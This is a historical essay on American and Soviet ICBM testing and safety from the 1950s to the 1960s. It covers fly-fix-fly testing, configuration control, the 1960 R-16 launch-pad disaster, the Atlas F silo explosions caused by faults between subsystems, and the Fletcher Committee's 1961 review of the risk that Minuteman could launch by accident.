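Earlier test results supported this emphasis on parts. According to figures that the services discussed around 1955, electronic components such as vacuum tubes, wires and relays caused about two-thirds of missile failures. Mechanical problems, mostly hydraulic leaks, caused about 20 percent. Engineers could test most of these parts on a bench for far less than a flight cost.

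Contractors also began to collect failure data more systematically. The Air Force required Convair to report component failures from late 1955 and extended the rule to other contractors in 1957. It later gathered the reports in a central computer file. Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers used statistics to set a reliability target for each component.

Its successor, Space Technology Laboratories, tested Atlas D components until they broke. Engineers put them in vacuum chambers and on vibration tables, exposed them to heat and humidity, and ran them together as connected systems. By 1959 they were also checking launch procedures and crew training. They were still learning from failures, but on the ground, where a broken part cost little and could be inspected.

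Colonel Edward Hall, Schriever's senior rocket engineer, thought the program needed engineering experiments more than scientific theory. He agreed to join only if Ramo-Wooldridge had no authority over him or his contractors. He objected to the firm's scientists, but the more thorough ground tests fit his own view of how to build a rocket.

### The dispute over reliability in 1960

The deployed missiles were still not dependable in 1960. The Air Force told Congress that they were about 80 percent reliable. Colonel Ray Soper, one of Schriever's deputies, looked into the figure that April and called it "optimistically inaccurate". According to Johnson, Soper's own estimate was 56 percent.

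Brigadier General Charles Terhune, formerly Schriever's technical director, worried about how little missile crews used their missiles. Aircraft crews flew often and wanted faults corrected because their lives depended on it. Missile crews had no such experience or motive, and he saw "a tendency to leave it alone so it won't blow up". A fault in a missile on alert could therefore stay hidden until someone tried to launch it.

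The Strategic Air Command was harsher. In October 1960 it told Air Force headquarters that in the year since it received its first Atlas missiles, it had had "zero probability" of launching one and hitting a target. It also asked for many more B-52 bombers. Its officers had a reason to put the case strongly, because they feared that missiles would replace their aircraft. But the missile program's own senior officers shared some of their doubts.

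Several investigations followed, especially after explosions at Vandenberg in March and December 1960. An Air Force board blamed inadequate testing and training, and poor control of quality and of changes to the missiles. It recommended a program called Golden Ram, which would add tests and improve procedures. In May 1961, a Defense Department study criticized the rushed test schedules, and a Senate subcommittee also concluded that they had been too optimistic. Test schedules were central to concurrency, which depended on testing and deployment keeping pace with each other.

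### Keeping track of every change

Meanwhile, investigators had discovered that some missiles on the launch pad did not match their drawings. Contractors, launch crews and Air Force staff had changed the missiles in a hurry without recording it. This undermined the most important step in fly-fix-fly, finding the cause of a failure. An engineer working from the drawings could rule out a part that was never on the missile, or miss a change made the night before.

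Space Technology Laboratories and the Air Force responded with configuration control, a formal system for matching each missile to its approved design. They took much of it from Boeing, which had developed similar methods for its aircraft and was then working on Minuteman. A board with members from every affected group had to approve each change. In Johnson's example, if an engineer raises a power supply from 5 volts to 7, every component that uses that power must change too, so the people responsible for those components need to know before anyone alters the missile.

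Managers soon also required engineers to estimate the cost and delay of each change, and the board rejected any change that came without an estimate. This helped the Air Force control the cost of design changes, which concurrency had made very large, because officials now saw these estimates before approving a change.

The Air Force introduced configuration control on Minuteman in the fall of 1959. The first Atlas under a control board was missile 33D, which flew on September 29, 1960, more than three years after the first Atlas test and a year after the Air Force declared Atlas operational.

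Configuration control made failures easier to diagnose and repairs less likely to cause new trouble, but the board reviewed only proposed changes, so a dangerous combination in the original design could go unnoticed if nobody wanted to change it. Systems engineers were better placed to find one. Under a 1956 agreement with the Air Force, Ramo-Wooldridge was responsible for solving problems between subsystems. But as Johnson summarizes the agreement, its purpose was to keep the subsystems technically compatible and on schedule, and the duties it listed for the firm did not include looking for possible accidents.

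## Soviet missile testing and the launch-pad disaster of 1960

The Soviet Union tested ICBMs in the same years with much the same technology, and it lost many of them too. The race with the United States put its engineers under similar pressure, but they worked in secret, with no reporters watching the launches and no Senate subcommittee asking about the failures.

The first Soviet ICBM, the R-7, came from Sergei Korolev's design bureau, a state organization near Moscow that did roughly the job Convair did for Atlas. The R-7 first flew on May 15, 1957, 27 days before Atlas. A fire in one of the strap-on boosters tore the booster loose after 88 seconds, and the missile broke up. On July 12, an electrical fault set the second R-7 spinning until it broke apart after 32 seconds. The third, on August 21, was the first missile to fly an intercontinental distance. The fourth succeeded on September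 7, and the next two put Sputnik 1 and Sputnik 2 into orbit on October 4 and November 3. Four of the six R-7 flights in 1957 succeeded, compared with one of three for Atlas.

Ground crews caused some of the later failures. Seven rockets of the R-7 family flew between January 20 and April 16, 1960, and three failed. One broke up because improper preparation made a steering engine explode, and another fell short because the crew had not completely filled a fuel tank. The improved military version, the R-7A, succeeded in 25 of 28 test launches between 1959 and 1967.

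### A missile that could stay fueled

The R-7 was a good space rocket but a poor weapon. Its liquid oxygen boiled away unless crews kept it extremely cold, and early R-7s took up to 20 hours to prepare for launch, according to *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi 2014), a history of the rivalry between Soviet rocket designers. Korolev's rival Mikhail Yangel proposed a missile called the R-16 that would burn a hydrazine fuel with nitric acid. Both are liquid at ordinary temperatures, so a fueled R-16 could wait for a launch order. They are also poisonous and corrosive, and they ignite on contact with each other, so an R-16 engine needed no igniter, but a valve that opened at the wrong moment could start it.

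Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, was in charge of the tests. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*, the first launch was planned for July 1961, but Nedelin decided to launch before November 7, 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. Yangel sent the first R-16 to the Baikonur test range in Kazakhstan in September 1960, with many technical problems still unsolved.

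### October 23 and 24, 1960

RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs what happened next from documents and eyewitness accounts published since 1989. Crews fueled the missile on October 23. The rules required everyone not needed for the work to leave before fueling, but Nedelin, Yangel and about 150 others stayed. The general who ran the range was Nedelin's subordinate and did not feel able to enforce the rules against him.

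At about this time the crew found a propellant leak of more than 140 drops a minute. The managers judged the leak acceptable as long as it was contained, and they assigned soldiers from a chemical unit to contain it. They had no procedure for draining the missile, and a drained missile could not have been used for another launch attempt because the propellants corroded it.

Thin membranes kept propellant out of the missile's engine lines until shortly before launch. Technicians then sent a command to burst the membranes in the second stage's oxidizer line, but flaws in the control panel's wiring sent it to the first stage, where it burst the membranes in the fuel line. The missile could now stay fueled for no more than two days. Minutes after the membranes burst, explosive devices on the valves of a first-stage engine fired by themselves, and a power distribution unit failed.

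The range commander later claimed that his team had proposed draining the missile and taking it off the pad, and that the managers had refused. By some accounts, Nedelin shouted that a nuclear war would leave no time for that. At about six that evening, the crew began replacing the valves and the power unit on the fueled missile, and the managers postponed the launch until the next day.

On October 24 Nedelin went back to the pad after another delay. Witnesses recalled that the Kremlin called at least twice that day to ask when the missile would fly. Nedelin sat in a chair 15 to 20 meters from the missile, and many of his subordinates had followed him there. Technicians were running tests and launch preparations in parallel to save time.

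The R-16 had a sequencer, a device that switched on the missile's systems in a set order. After one test, someone left it in its post-launch position. By the time the crew in the command bunker noticed, other technicians had switched on the batteries in both stages and burst the second stage's membranes. Only one valve still kept the propellants out of the second-stage engine. A witness reportedly heard someone answer "Go ahead" when asked whether to turn the sequencer back to zero.

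On its way back, the sequencer passed the point where it gave a backup command to start the second-stage engine in case the main system failed in flight. The batteries were live, so the valve opened. At 6:45 p.m., about half an hour before the planned launch, the engine ignited above the fully fueled first stage and burned through the first stage's fuel tank. The fireball was up to 120 meters across. About 250 people were near the missile, and a fence and melting tar slowed those who ran.

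Yangel survived because he was on a cigarette break outside the launch complex. One of the engineers with him and a non-smoking colleague who came along had hoped to talk him into another delay during the break.

The sequencer worked as designed. If the crew had reset it before switching on the batteries, the command would have had no power to open the valve. If the second stage's membranes had still been intact, the open valve would have let no propellant through. The R-16 received a command meant for flight while it was still on the ground, with hundreds of people around it. The same kind of interface hazard had destroyed a Titan in August 1959, when a shutdown command meant for use on the ground reached the missile in the air.

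### How many people died

The Soviet government kept the casualty figures secret, and the published totals differ widely.

| Deaths | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| 54 | The Soviet government, in 1989 |
| 78 | A state commission's report of 1994: 74 at the site and 4 in the hospital |
| 92 | The range's casualty list of October 1960, plus later deaths |
| 100 | An Italian news agency in December 1960, from undisclosed sources |
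| 126 | The Russian space agency in 2010, using a figure from the rocket engineer Boris Chertok; it gave a possible range of 60 to 150 |
| Up to 300 | The Guardian in 1965, citing the spy Oleg Penkovsky |

The number killed at once is the best documented. The range's list names 57 soldiers and officers and 17 civilians, and the 1994 report also gives 74 deaths at the site, though the two sources disagree about the injured. RussianSpaceWeb reaches a total of 92 by adding 16 people who died later and two soldiers whose bodies searchers found outside the site after officials had submitted the list. But it also reports that 84 soldiers and officers were buried in a mass grave at the range, ten more than the 74 military dead included in the 92, so the official total may be too low.

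### What the inquiry changed

Leonid Brezhnev, then a senior Communist Party official, arrived the next morning with investigators who were hardly independent. One of them, Konstantin Rudnev, headed the state committee for defense technology. Rudnev's deputy had helped to supervise the R-16 tests and died of his injuries 11 days after the fire. Brezhnev told the staff that he did not intend to punish anyone, since the guilty had already been punished.

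Besides looking for the person who turned the switch, the commission criticized the test managers for trusting a complex missile too much and making decisions without thorough analysis. It named the control system's design as the direct cause, because it allowed the engine valve to open during preparations, and noted that no earlier test had revealed this. NOVA Online's *Mishaps of the Space Age* instead blames a bad wiring connection, which technicians could fix on one missile, whereas a design that accepts a dangerous command puts every R-16 at risk.

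The commission recommended more tests of the control system, a review of the order of launch preparations, and better safety measures. It also wanted workers to restore the pad within 10 to 15 days so that testing could resume in November.

Testing resumed on February 2, 1961, 101 days after the fire. RussianSpaceWeb's *The R-16 intercontinental ballistic missile* reports that by then a new head of the control-system bureau had upgraded the missile's controls. It also reports that General Andrei Sokolov, who replaced Nedelin as chairman of the test commission, had made named individuals responsible for each technical problem and required full written records of the work in the assembly building. American managers had begun to impose similar discipline on Minuteman and Atlas, though mainly to keep track of design changes.

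The flights themselves went on as before. Yangel's team launched 22 missiles in under nine months, on average one every 13 days.

| R-16 flights in 1961 | Total | Normal | Far off target | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2 to August 13 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| September 4 to October 28 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

Accuracy improved too. The first normal flight, in May, landed more than 5 kilometers beyond its target and more than 6 to the right, but one in September landed within a kilometer of its target. The armed forces accepted the missile on October 20, eight days before the last test.

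Soviet managers could reasonably conclude from this that their method worked, since in less than a year flying and fixing had turned a missile that nearly always failed into one that usually flew as planned. But the danger that killed Nedelin came from working around a fueled missile, and range and accuracy didn't measure that danger. A good flight record reveals little about it either. The Vostok-2M rocket had flown for 16 years with a single failure in flight, but in March 1980 one exploded while crews were fueling it at Plesetsk, a launch site north of Moscow, and 48 people died.

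### Secrecy and rival designers

The Soviet news agency announced that Nedelin had died in an air crash on October 24. Officials advised relatives of the other victims to give the same story. The CIA had no evidence of a Soviet air crash that day, according to The Space Review, but American intelligence took years to work out what the launch-pad accident meant for the missile program. The Soviet public first learned the truth in April 1989, from the magazine *Ogonyok*.

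Secrecy did harm on the first night, when officials refused to tell the local hospital which chemicals had poisoned the survivors until doctors had asked several times. It also kept foreign engineers from learning from the disaster, just as American designers were preparing a new version of Titan with similar propellants. Other accidents may have been hidden permanently, since Encyclopedia Astronautica suggests that officials regularly ordered staff at the range's museum to destroy records.

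Secrecy's effect on learning inside the Soviet program is harder to judge. The leading designers knew about the R-16 accident without reading about it in *Ogonyok*. Valentin Glushko, the country's foremost designer of rocket engines, sat on the missile's test commission, and his bureau had built its main engines. The head of the directorate that tested Korolev's R-7s died on the pad, where he had gone to get Nedelin's signature on some papers. But rival designers who knew about the accident could still draw different lessons from it.

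Siddiqi describes design bureaus that competed fiercely for contracts and chief designers who exaggerated what their systems could do. In late 1961 and early 1962, Glushko pressed Korolev to use storable propellants in the N1, a giant new rocket. Glushko conceded that the propellants were toxic but argued that nobody had been poisoned where crews strictly followed the launch-site rules, and that storable-propellant engines had never leaked.

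Glushko wrote this just over a year after the R-16 leaked and burned on its pad. His claim about poisoning could still be literally true, because Nedelin and his staff had broken the rules. But it shifted the blame from the propellants to the people near them, much like a finding of pilot error. Korolev replied that propellants which ignite on contact need much tighter joints and that crews would need masks and suits. Neither man cites the R-16 in Siddiqi's summary of their arguments.

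In July 1962 a commission of scientists, officers and engineers chose the propellants Korolev had proposed, liquid oxygen and kerosene, partly because they were safer. Soviet officials could therefore consider a hazard before a rocket was built, at least when one designer had a reason to raise it against another.

### The N1 moon rocket

Glushko refused to build engines for the N1, so Korolev relied on Nikolai Kuznetsov, an aircraft engine designer whose bureau had never flown a rocket engine. Glushko's work took up most of the country's main test site for rocket engines. Kuznetsov's engines came late, and the program decided not to build a ground stand large enough to fire the N1's whole first stage. Yangel's team, by contrast, had tested the propulsion units of both R-16 stages on the ground two months before the fire.

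The N1 needed such a test more than most rockets did. RussianSpaceWeb reports that designers added six engines to the 24 planned for its first stage, to raise its payload for a moon landing. If each of the 30 engines had an independent 1 percent chance of failing during a flight, the chance of at least one failure would be 26 percent (1 − 0.99^30). Engineers could lower that figure by testing engines one at a time, but those tests would not reveal how 30 engines firing together would shake the stage or affect one another through shared fuel lines and controls.

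The first N1 flight, on February 21, 1969, exposed a fault in the control system, which shut down two engines within seconds of liftoff. The controls raised the power of the remaining engines, then cut it back at 25 seconds because the stage was vibrating too much. The rocket crashed after about a minute. The second N1 fell back onto its launch pad later that year. The third failed in June 1971 and the fourth on November 23, 1972. The government suspended the program in 1974 and kept the N1 secret until 1989. NASA's Saturn V moon rocket also flew complete from its first launch, a practice called all-up testing, but NASA had already fired the Saturn V's first stage on the ground.

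Money explains the N1's missing test stand better than indifference to danger does, and nobody can know how many of the four rockets a stand would have saved. Soviet leaders did require more analysis before approving new weapons. A 1966 decree required designers to circulate a detailed technical justification before taking a proposal to the top leadership. Siddiqi attributes the decree to the growing power of the chief designers, and an official history credits it with cutting wasteful spending.

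The Soviet program lost a marshal, scores of engineers and soldiers, and many missiles, yet it kept relying on flight tests to find faults. One country's experience cannot establish how much the American losses mattered to the Air Force, but it makes those losses, on their own, a poor explanation for why the US abandoned fly-fix-fly.

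## Missile silo explosions and faults between subsystems, 1960 to 1965

American missiles also blew up on the ground, some of them during exercises with no planned launch. Atlas and Titan I burned kerosene with liquid oxygen. The kerosene could stay in a missile on alert, but the oxygen would have boiled away, as it did in the Soviet R-7, so crews loaded it in the last minutes before a launch.

Crews of the early Atlas models stood the missile upright in the open before filling it. This usually left the missile exposed to attack for fifteen minutes or more, according to *LOX and RP-1* (Simpson, 2006), an article for an association of former missile crews. The Air Force therefore put Atlas F and Titan I in underground silos, where the crew loaded the oxygen before an elevator lifted the full missile to the surface.

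A Titan I silo was 161 feet deep and 40 feet across, according to David Stumpf in the Journal of the Air Force Historical Foundation (2025). In an Atlas F silo, the missile held 12,000 gallons of kerosene, and the crew added 18,600 gallons of oxygen. Diesel generators, pumps, fans and control wiring shared the same shaft. The silo protected the missile from attack but left leaking fuel and oxygen little room to disperse.

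These are some of the main ground accidents involving Atlas, Titan I and Minuteman:

| Date | Missile and site | Activity | Casualties | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 3, 1960 | Titan I test silo, Vandenberg, California | Lowering a fully loaded missile | None | Elevator brake failed |
| May 11, 1963 | Atlas-Agena space rocket, Vandenberg | Filling the tanks | None reported | Gas bubble in the filling system shook a connection loose |
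| Jun 1, 1963 | Atlas F, Walker site 1, New Mexico | Draining oxygen after an exercise | None | Contaminated oxygen or broken bolts in a filter |
| Feb 13, 1964 | Atlas F, Walker site 5 | Checking a spill after an exercise | None | Fuel leak, a commander's error and design faults |
| Mar 9, 1964 | Atlas F, Walker site 2 | Repairing a stuck elevator during an exercise | None | Crew kept a vent valve closed |
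| Apr 3, 1964 | Atlas F, Vandenberg | Training launch | None reported | Stuck valve kept an engine from starting |
| May 14, 1964 | Atlas F, Altus site 6, Oklahoma | Loading oxygen after modifications | None | Probably a misaligned oxygen connection |
| Dec 5, 1964 | Minuteman, Ellsworth, South Dakota | Repairing a security system | None reported | Retrorocket fired and the reentry vehicle fell |

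Simpson gives the causes of the accidents at the Vandenberg silo and in the four exercises at Walker and Altus. He relied heavily on the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Series of Explosions of Air Force's Atlas F Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (1964), a record of hearings where Air Force officers described each of them. Another Titan I exploded in its silo near Beale Air Force Base in California on May 24, 1962. *Beale 851-C Titan 1 Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Base, California* describes an oxygen leak, then black smoke, then an explosion minutes after everyone had reached the surface.

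Luck played some part in these escapes. At Walker site 1, the crew sent technicians to the silo because an indicator showed that an oxygen drain valve was no longer fully open. The technicians found the last door hard to move because pressure was building on the other side. At about the same moment, a television monitor showed sparks, and the crew called them back. The silo exploded about a minute later.

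Leveson writes that four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within eighteen months of the fleet becoming operational. The record broadly supports her. The explosions at Walker and Altus came within a single year, and Simpson says Atlas had been operational for less than a year when the first one happened.

The crews were practicing the launch procedure up to the point of firing the engines. Later in 1963, the Strategic Air Command began requiring such an exercise on each missile at least every 90 days. At that pace, 71 missiles would go through about 290 exercises a year, so four explosions would mean roughly one explosion per 70 exercises. This estimate is rough because the requirement started partway through the period. Before the Air Force accepted a silo, the contractor had to complete only one final exercise successfully. A silo with a 1-in-70 chance of exploding would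 pass a single exercise almost 99 percent of the time.

### The test silo at Vandenberg

The Air Force built the Vandenberg test silo to find out whether Titan I's ground equipment worked together. It accepted the site in June 1960, and crews installed a missile on October 16, according to the Cape Canaveral Space Force Museum's *VAFB Operational Silo Test Facility (OSTF)*. The accident followed seven weeks later:

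1. On December 3, the crew loaded the missile with both kerosene and oxygen to prepare for a test launch.
2. When the loading test was over, the elevator began lowering the missile back into the silo with its tanks full.
3. The elevator's brake failed.
4. The missile fell to the bottom and exploded, destroying itself and the silo.

The museum's short chronology puts the explosion before the fall, but Simpson's account, which puts the fall first, fits the brake failure better. The Air Force never repaired the site.

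The brake failed, and neither Simpson nor the museum explains why. The procedure made that failure far more destructive, because the crew lowered the missile with all its fuel and oxygen aboard. If they had drained the oxygen at the surface, the fall would still have wrecked the missile, but there would have been much less to feed an explosion.

Planners had meant to put the control center 75 feet from the next Vandenberg test silo, but after the explosion they moved it to 1,200 feet, according to the Cape Canaveral Space Force Museum's *VAFB Silo Launch Test Facility (SLTF)*. Before the explosion, then, managers had been willing to put a crew within 75 feet of a loaded missile. They had also chosen to rehearse with both propellants, which made the test realistic but meant that a fault in the elevator could destroy everything the test was meant to check.

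In later exercises on operational missiles, the Air Force prohibited crews, for nuclear safety, from having kerosene, oxygen and the reentry vehicle on a missile together. Titan I crews normally removed the kerosene. Atlas crews removed the reentry vehicle instead, because an Atlas with empty tanks would collapse unless they kept it pressurized or stretched. The rule therefore kept the warhead away from a fire on both missiles, but it kept the fuel away from the oxygen only on Titan I. That may be one reason why, in Simpson's account, the exercises destroyed four Atlas F silos but no operational Titan I silo.

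### Fifty minutes at Walker site 5

The explosion of February 13, 1964, happened during an inspection of the missile wing. An evaluation crew was watching the crew on duty.

1. At about 10:10 a.m., the duty crew began the last exercise the inspection required. Four minutes later they saw a low oxygen reading, judged it noncritical and carried on.
2. As the elevator lifted the missile off its ground connections, a camera showed liquid spilling near the launch platform. Estimates of the amount ranged from 5 to 50 gallons.
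3. The missile reached the surface at 10:21, and the exercise counted as a success. The crew delayed lowering it so that they could investigate the spill. A team looked for fuel at the top of the silo and found none, and the inspectors left.
4. At 10:31, the squadron commander ordered the crew to switch off a power circuit called the "nonessential bus". It supplied the pumps that cooled the diesel generators, the main exhaust fan and the pump for the fire-fighting fog.
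5. The main diesel generator overheated, and the crew started the spare.
6. The crew could not control the pressure in the raised missile's tanks without a test set. While an operator was connecting one, he heard a popping sound and then saw liquid oxygen spraying from the main filling connection.
7. At 11:00, the power failed and the silo exploded.

The investigating board concluded that the spilled liquid was kerosene. Its vapor mixed with hot exhaust from the overheated generator and caught fire. The fire burned wires in the missile's control equipment, and this opened the valve for filling and draining the oxygen. The missile held thousands of gallons of oxygen, and the oxygen pouring into the silo caused the explosion.

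The fuel line leaked, but it's debatable whether any part had failed. Afterward the Air Force told crews to drain the line for 20 minutes before each exercise, and engineers designed a valve to stop it leaking. The earlier procedure, then, could leave fuel in a line that the crew was about to disconnect. The search was also inadequate, because the team checked the top of the silo although the camera had shown the spill on level 8.

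The layout put a hot engine in the same shaft as the fuel. A single circuit controlled the cooling, ventilation and fire protection, so the crew lost all three together. The arrangement of the control wiring also allowed fire damage to open the oxygen valve. The board described the wiring panel and the fuel drain line as design deficiencies.

It also found that the commander was wrong to cut the power. He may have wanted to reduce the risk of a spark near a possible fuel leak, but Simpson doesn't give his reason. He acted on advice from the evaluation crew, who had taken part in ten exercises. If even they did not know that switching off the "nonessential" circuit could overheat a generator beside leaking fuel, they were unlikely to learn it from more practice in the same exercise.

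### Why designers missed these hazards

Leveson writes that nobody on the early Atlas and Titan programs was specifically responsible for system safety. Each designer, manager and engineer was responsible for the reliability of their own component or subsystem, so many problems between subsystems went unnoticed.

At site 5, the electrical designer could reasonably have called a circuit nonessential because the missile could launch without it. The diesel designer could assume a supply of cooling water, and the designer of the oxygen valve could assume intact wires. These assumptions were fine while everything else in the silo was normal. Someone needed to ask how a fuel leak would affect all of them at once, but that was outside each designer's job. Systems engineers checked that the subsystems were compatible, but compatibility did not rule out a fire.

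The Air Force's Directorate of Aerospace Safety described other cases in 41 short briefs for missile designers, numbered as a 1963 series. At some missile sites, builders had paved the oxygen transfer areas with asphalt, which is a good paving material but can burn or explode in contact with liquid oxygen. The directorate attributed such mistakes to site contractors' freedom to choose their own materials. At other sites, designers had put revolving doors at the bottom of staircases, and one person died, though neither the stairs nor the door was faulty.

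The briefs also describe a cruise missile lost in flight. Switching on one component sent a small current through a faulty path to the electrical ground, which set off a second component and destroyed the missile. Testing either component alone would not have revealed that path.

Engineers at different companies rarely heard about one another's mistakes. The directorate says that the Air Force and industry had tried several times to set up a system for sharing information about design faults, but the number of companies and the speed of change made this extremely difficult.

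One brief gives an example of an interface hazard. A missile silo had an elevator and a heavy door at the top. The specifications required the elevator to raise the missile on command and the door to open and close on command. Suppose engineers test each one 500 times and it works every time. Then, during maintenance, someone presses the elevator button while the door is closed. The elevator raises the missile and the door stays closed, both as specified, and the missile is crushed between them.

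A normal countdown would hide the problem. In Stumpf's timetable for Titan I, the doors took 50 seconds to open, and the elevator started as soon as they finished. Crews could practice that sequence many times without sending the two commands in the wrong order. The Air Force fixed the silo described in the brief with an interlock, which stops the elevator from moving while the door is closed. But launching then depends on the interlock's sensor. If the sensor wrongly reports a closed door, the elevator won't move and the missile can't launch.

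Connections can also make a system less reliable. Another brief describes a missile subsystem that engineers had designed to be extremely reliable. Its control and power lines ran through cables shared with other subsystems and through several plugs in a row, which the directorate says cut reliability by "more than one order of magnitude".

For example, if a subsystem fails once in 1,000 uses, and its signal must also pass through ten plugs that each fail once in 1,000, the chance of a failure somewhere is 1 − 0.999^11, or about 1.1 percent. That is eleven times the subsystem's own rate. Bench tests of the subsystem alone would not detect the plug failures, however many tests were run.

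### How many combinations there are

The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of subsystems. Each of n subsystems can affect n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1)/2 different pairs. Increasing the number of subsystems from 10 to 40 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 780, about seventeen times as many.

Even 780 pairs might be manageable if an engineer could check each one. But the explosion at site 5 involved at least five things: the fuel line, the power circuit, the generator, the exhaust fan and the wiring for the oxygen valve. An engineer could examine the fuel line with the generator and find no problem as long as the cooling and ventilation worked. The numbers are much larger for groups of three or five:

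| Subsystems | Pairs | Groups of three | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 252 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 | 658,008 |

These counts include only one condition per subsystem. The silo door and elevator are one pair, but the danger depends on whether the door is open and whether the elevator is moving. If each subsystem has three possible conditions, each pair has nine combinations, and 45 pairs have 405. The order of events and the crew's actions also matter.

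Drawings also leave out some of the ways in which subsystems affect each other. At site 5, vapor carried the danger between the fuel line and the generator because they shared a space, though nobody had designed them to connect. The directorate found fuel and oxygen lines running through the same area of a missile site, where leaks from both could form a gel that might explode if struck. It recommended putting the lines on opposite sides of the facility, so that this pair would no longer need monitoring.

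Most of these combinations are harmless or can't occur. A designer can rule out thousands of them by adding a wall or running two wires in separate cables. The total therefore measures how many combinations an engineer would have to consider, which is larger than the number of hazards they would find.

### How much broken parts explain

Many of the accidents began with a broken or badly fitted part, so a reliability engineer could object that much of this is irrelevant. Better brakes would have saved the Vandenberg silo. At Walker site 1, the board suspected either contaminated oxygen or a broken bolt that let a filter move and create friction. Cleaner oxygen and stronger bolts would have addressed both possible causes. On April 3, 1964, an Atlas F fell over and exploded because a stuck valve kept one engine from starting, according to the AllThingsAtlas Historical Center's *Atlas Missile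 3F*.

The Air Force's own briefs partly support this view. By a rough count, only about a dozen of the 41 are mainly about one subsystem or activity interfering with another. Most deal with familiar engineering problems such as cut seals, rough valve seats, weak hose connectors and corrosion. Thorough inspection and testing of parts could have prevented many of these faults.

Walker site 2 is much harder to explain this way. On March 9, 1964, the elevator stopped after lifting a loaded missile about three feet, and an alarm warned of oxygen in the silo. The missile had a valve to relieve pressure as its oxygen boiled. The commander of the evaluation crew decided to keep the valve closed, because opening it would have released more oxygen into a silo where men were about to work on the elevator.

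Pressure in the oxygen tank rose past 30 pounds per square inch, and the valve opened automatically to protect the tank. Very cold liquid oxygen sprayed onto the steel ropes that held up the launch platform, and the ropes broke. The missile dropped three feet, rupturing the wall between its fuel and oxygen tanks.

A broken elevator started this accident, but the valve that brought down the missile worked properly. The board named the crew's judgment as the basic cause, since opening the valve earlier would have kept the pressure at a safe level. That was true but incomplete, because the valve still pointed at the ropes. The evaluation crew had taken part in 13 exercises, more than any other crew Simpson mentions in these accidents. All seven previous exercises with the missile at site 2 had failed, so managers also had reason to doubt the missile before they ordered an eighth.

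Day's *Not a bang, but a whimper* describes an Atlas-Agena accident that is also good evidence for the interface explanation. A gas bubble in the equipment for filling the rocket caused a surge that shook loose a connection inside the rocket. Atlas depended on internal pressure to hold its shape, so it collapsed. The connection failed, but the force that broke it came from the ground equipment.

The Minuteman accident at Ellsworth may be another. Two airmen were checking a security system when a retrorocket fired below the reentry vehicle, according to the Defense Department summary in The Broken Arrow Project's *December 5, 1964*. The reentry vehicle, which carried a nuclear warhead, fell about 75 feet to the floor of the silo. The work on the security system may have set off the rocket, which few people would expect, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

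Simpson describes the causes of five silo explosions. Faults between subsystems explain the explosions at Walker sites 2 and 5 well. They explain the Altus explosion only partly, because its probable cause was a bad joint between the silo's oxygen line and the missile's, but a fire-fighting valve also failed to open. The other two look more like ordinary failures made worse by their surroundings. Leveson's broader statement that investigators traced many early losses to faults in design, operations and management fits this record better than any claim that the parts were sound.

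The four Atlas F explosions also show how little each repair did to prevent the next accident. After site 1, crews began testing the oxygen for contamination, which could not have prevented the fuel fire at site 5. Draining the fuel line would not have kept the ropes from breaking at site 2, where the missile blew up 25 days after the one at site 5. The Altus silo had just been modified to correct earlier faults in Atlas. During that work the contractor noticed that the oxygen connections were misaligned, and the records listed the problem as fixed.

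## Minuteman and the events that could not be tested, 1960 to 1966

Minuteman burned solid propellant, so its crews never had to load liquid oxygen. This removed the hazard behind the Atlas F explosions, but also a barrier to launching by mistake. An Atlas could not leave its silo until people had spent several minutes filling it, whereas a Minuteman needed only the right electrical signals. The Air Force required each Minuteman to launch within two minutes of an order.

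By late 1960 Defense Department officials were raising concerns about how the new missile would operate. Flight tests could answer some of their questions, such as whether a Minuteman would reach its target after an intentional launch. But they could not show that a missile would stay in its silo for ten years without launching by accident, or that a force of missiles would still receive and execute commands after nuclear warheads had exploded nearby. The first clear failure of either kind would itself be a disaster, so engineers would learn of the fault too late to repair it.

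### The Fletcher Committee

In July 1961 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara wrote to the Secretary of the Air Force about Minuteman's flexibility and safety. Within two weeks the Air Force had set terms for a study committee led by James Fletcher of the Space General Corporation. Its members came from Bell Telephone Laboratories, Harvard, Caltech, the RAND Corporation, the CIA and elsewhere. The committee delivered its findings on September 27 in the U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961).

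The Air Force asked them to find ways to give commanders more choice of targets and of how many missiles to fire. It also asked them to assess whether Minuteman's precautions met a June 1960 Defense Department safety directive, to consider what safety rules suited highly automated nuclear weapons, and to suggest how independent engineers should analyze the launch controls.

Those controls were unusually complex. Each squadron had 50 missiles in unattended silos, and buried cables linked them to five control centers, each staffed by two officers. About 1,000 wires ran from each center into a network that carried launch orders, test commands and reports on the missiles' condition. Launch orders from two centers started the countdown immediately. If an attack left only one center working, its crew could launch the squadron's missiles after six hours.

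The committee rejected fly-fix-fly for such a system because the risks were "too great to wait for experience to show up deficiencies." Its engineering subcommittee added that the only effective test of safety against unwanted launch would be the deployed force itself, "600 poised missiles scattered about the north-central portions of the United States."

Even that test would have been weak, because ten years without an accidental launch from 600 missiles would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about one launch per 2,000 missile-years. At that rate, 600 missiles would still have about three accidental launches every ten years.

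The committee found that Minuteman's precautions met the 1960 directive, with reservations about fires and intruders. But the directive dealt mainly with people handling nuclear weapons, and machines did much of the work in Minuteman. A design could therefore meet the directive without adequately guarding against the most important danger, accidental launch. The engineering subcommittee rated Minuteman's design unsatisfactory at preventing the accidental launch of one missile and marginal at preventing that of a whole squadron.

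One weak point was an electromechanical decoder in each silo, which checked the launch code at a late stage. It moved one step for each correct bit of an 18-bit code and returned to the start after any wrong bit. There are 262,144 such codes. The subcommittee estimated that if a fault fed the decoder random signals at about ten codes a second, it would probably trigger a launch within about 15 hours. The average wait would be about seven hours. Driving the decoder took a large current, but the subcommittee thought a failing power supply might provide one.

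The committee proposed making the decoder wait at least a minute after each wrong code. That would raise the average from seven hours to about six months, long enough for a maintenance crew to have a fair chance of finding the fault.

Another weakness came from a safety feature. If one center ordered a launch by mistake, another could send an inhibit order to stop it. But the missiles then stayed primed until someone had visited every silo, and in the meantime a single launch order from a different center would fire them. The squadron would thus have one less safeguard just when its crews were most alarmed. The committee wanted the missiles to reset themselves after a short delay.

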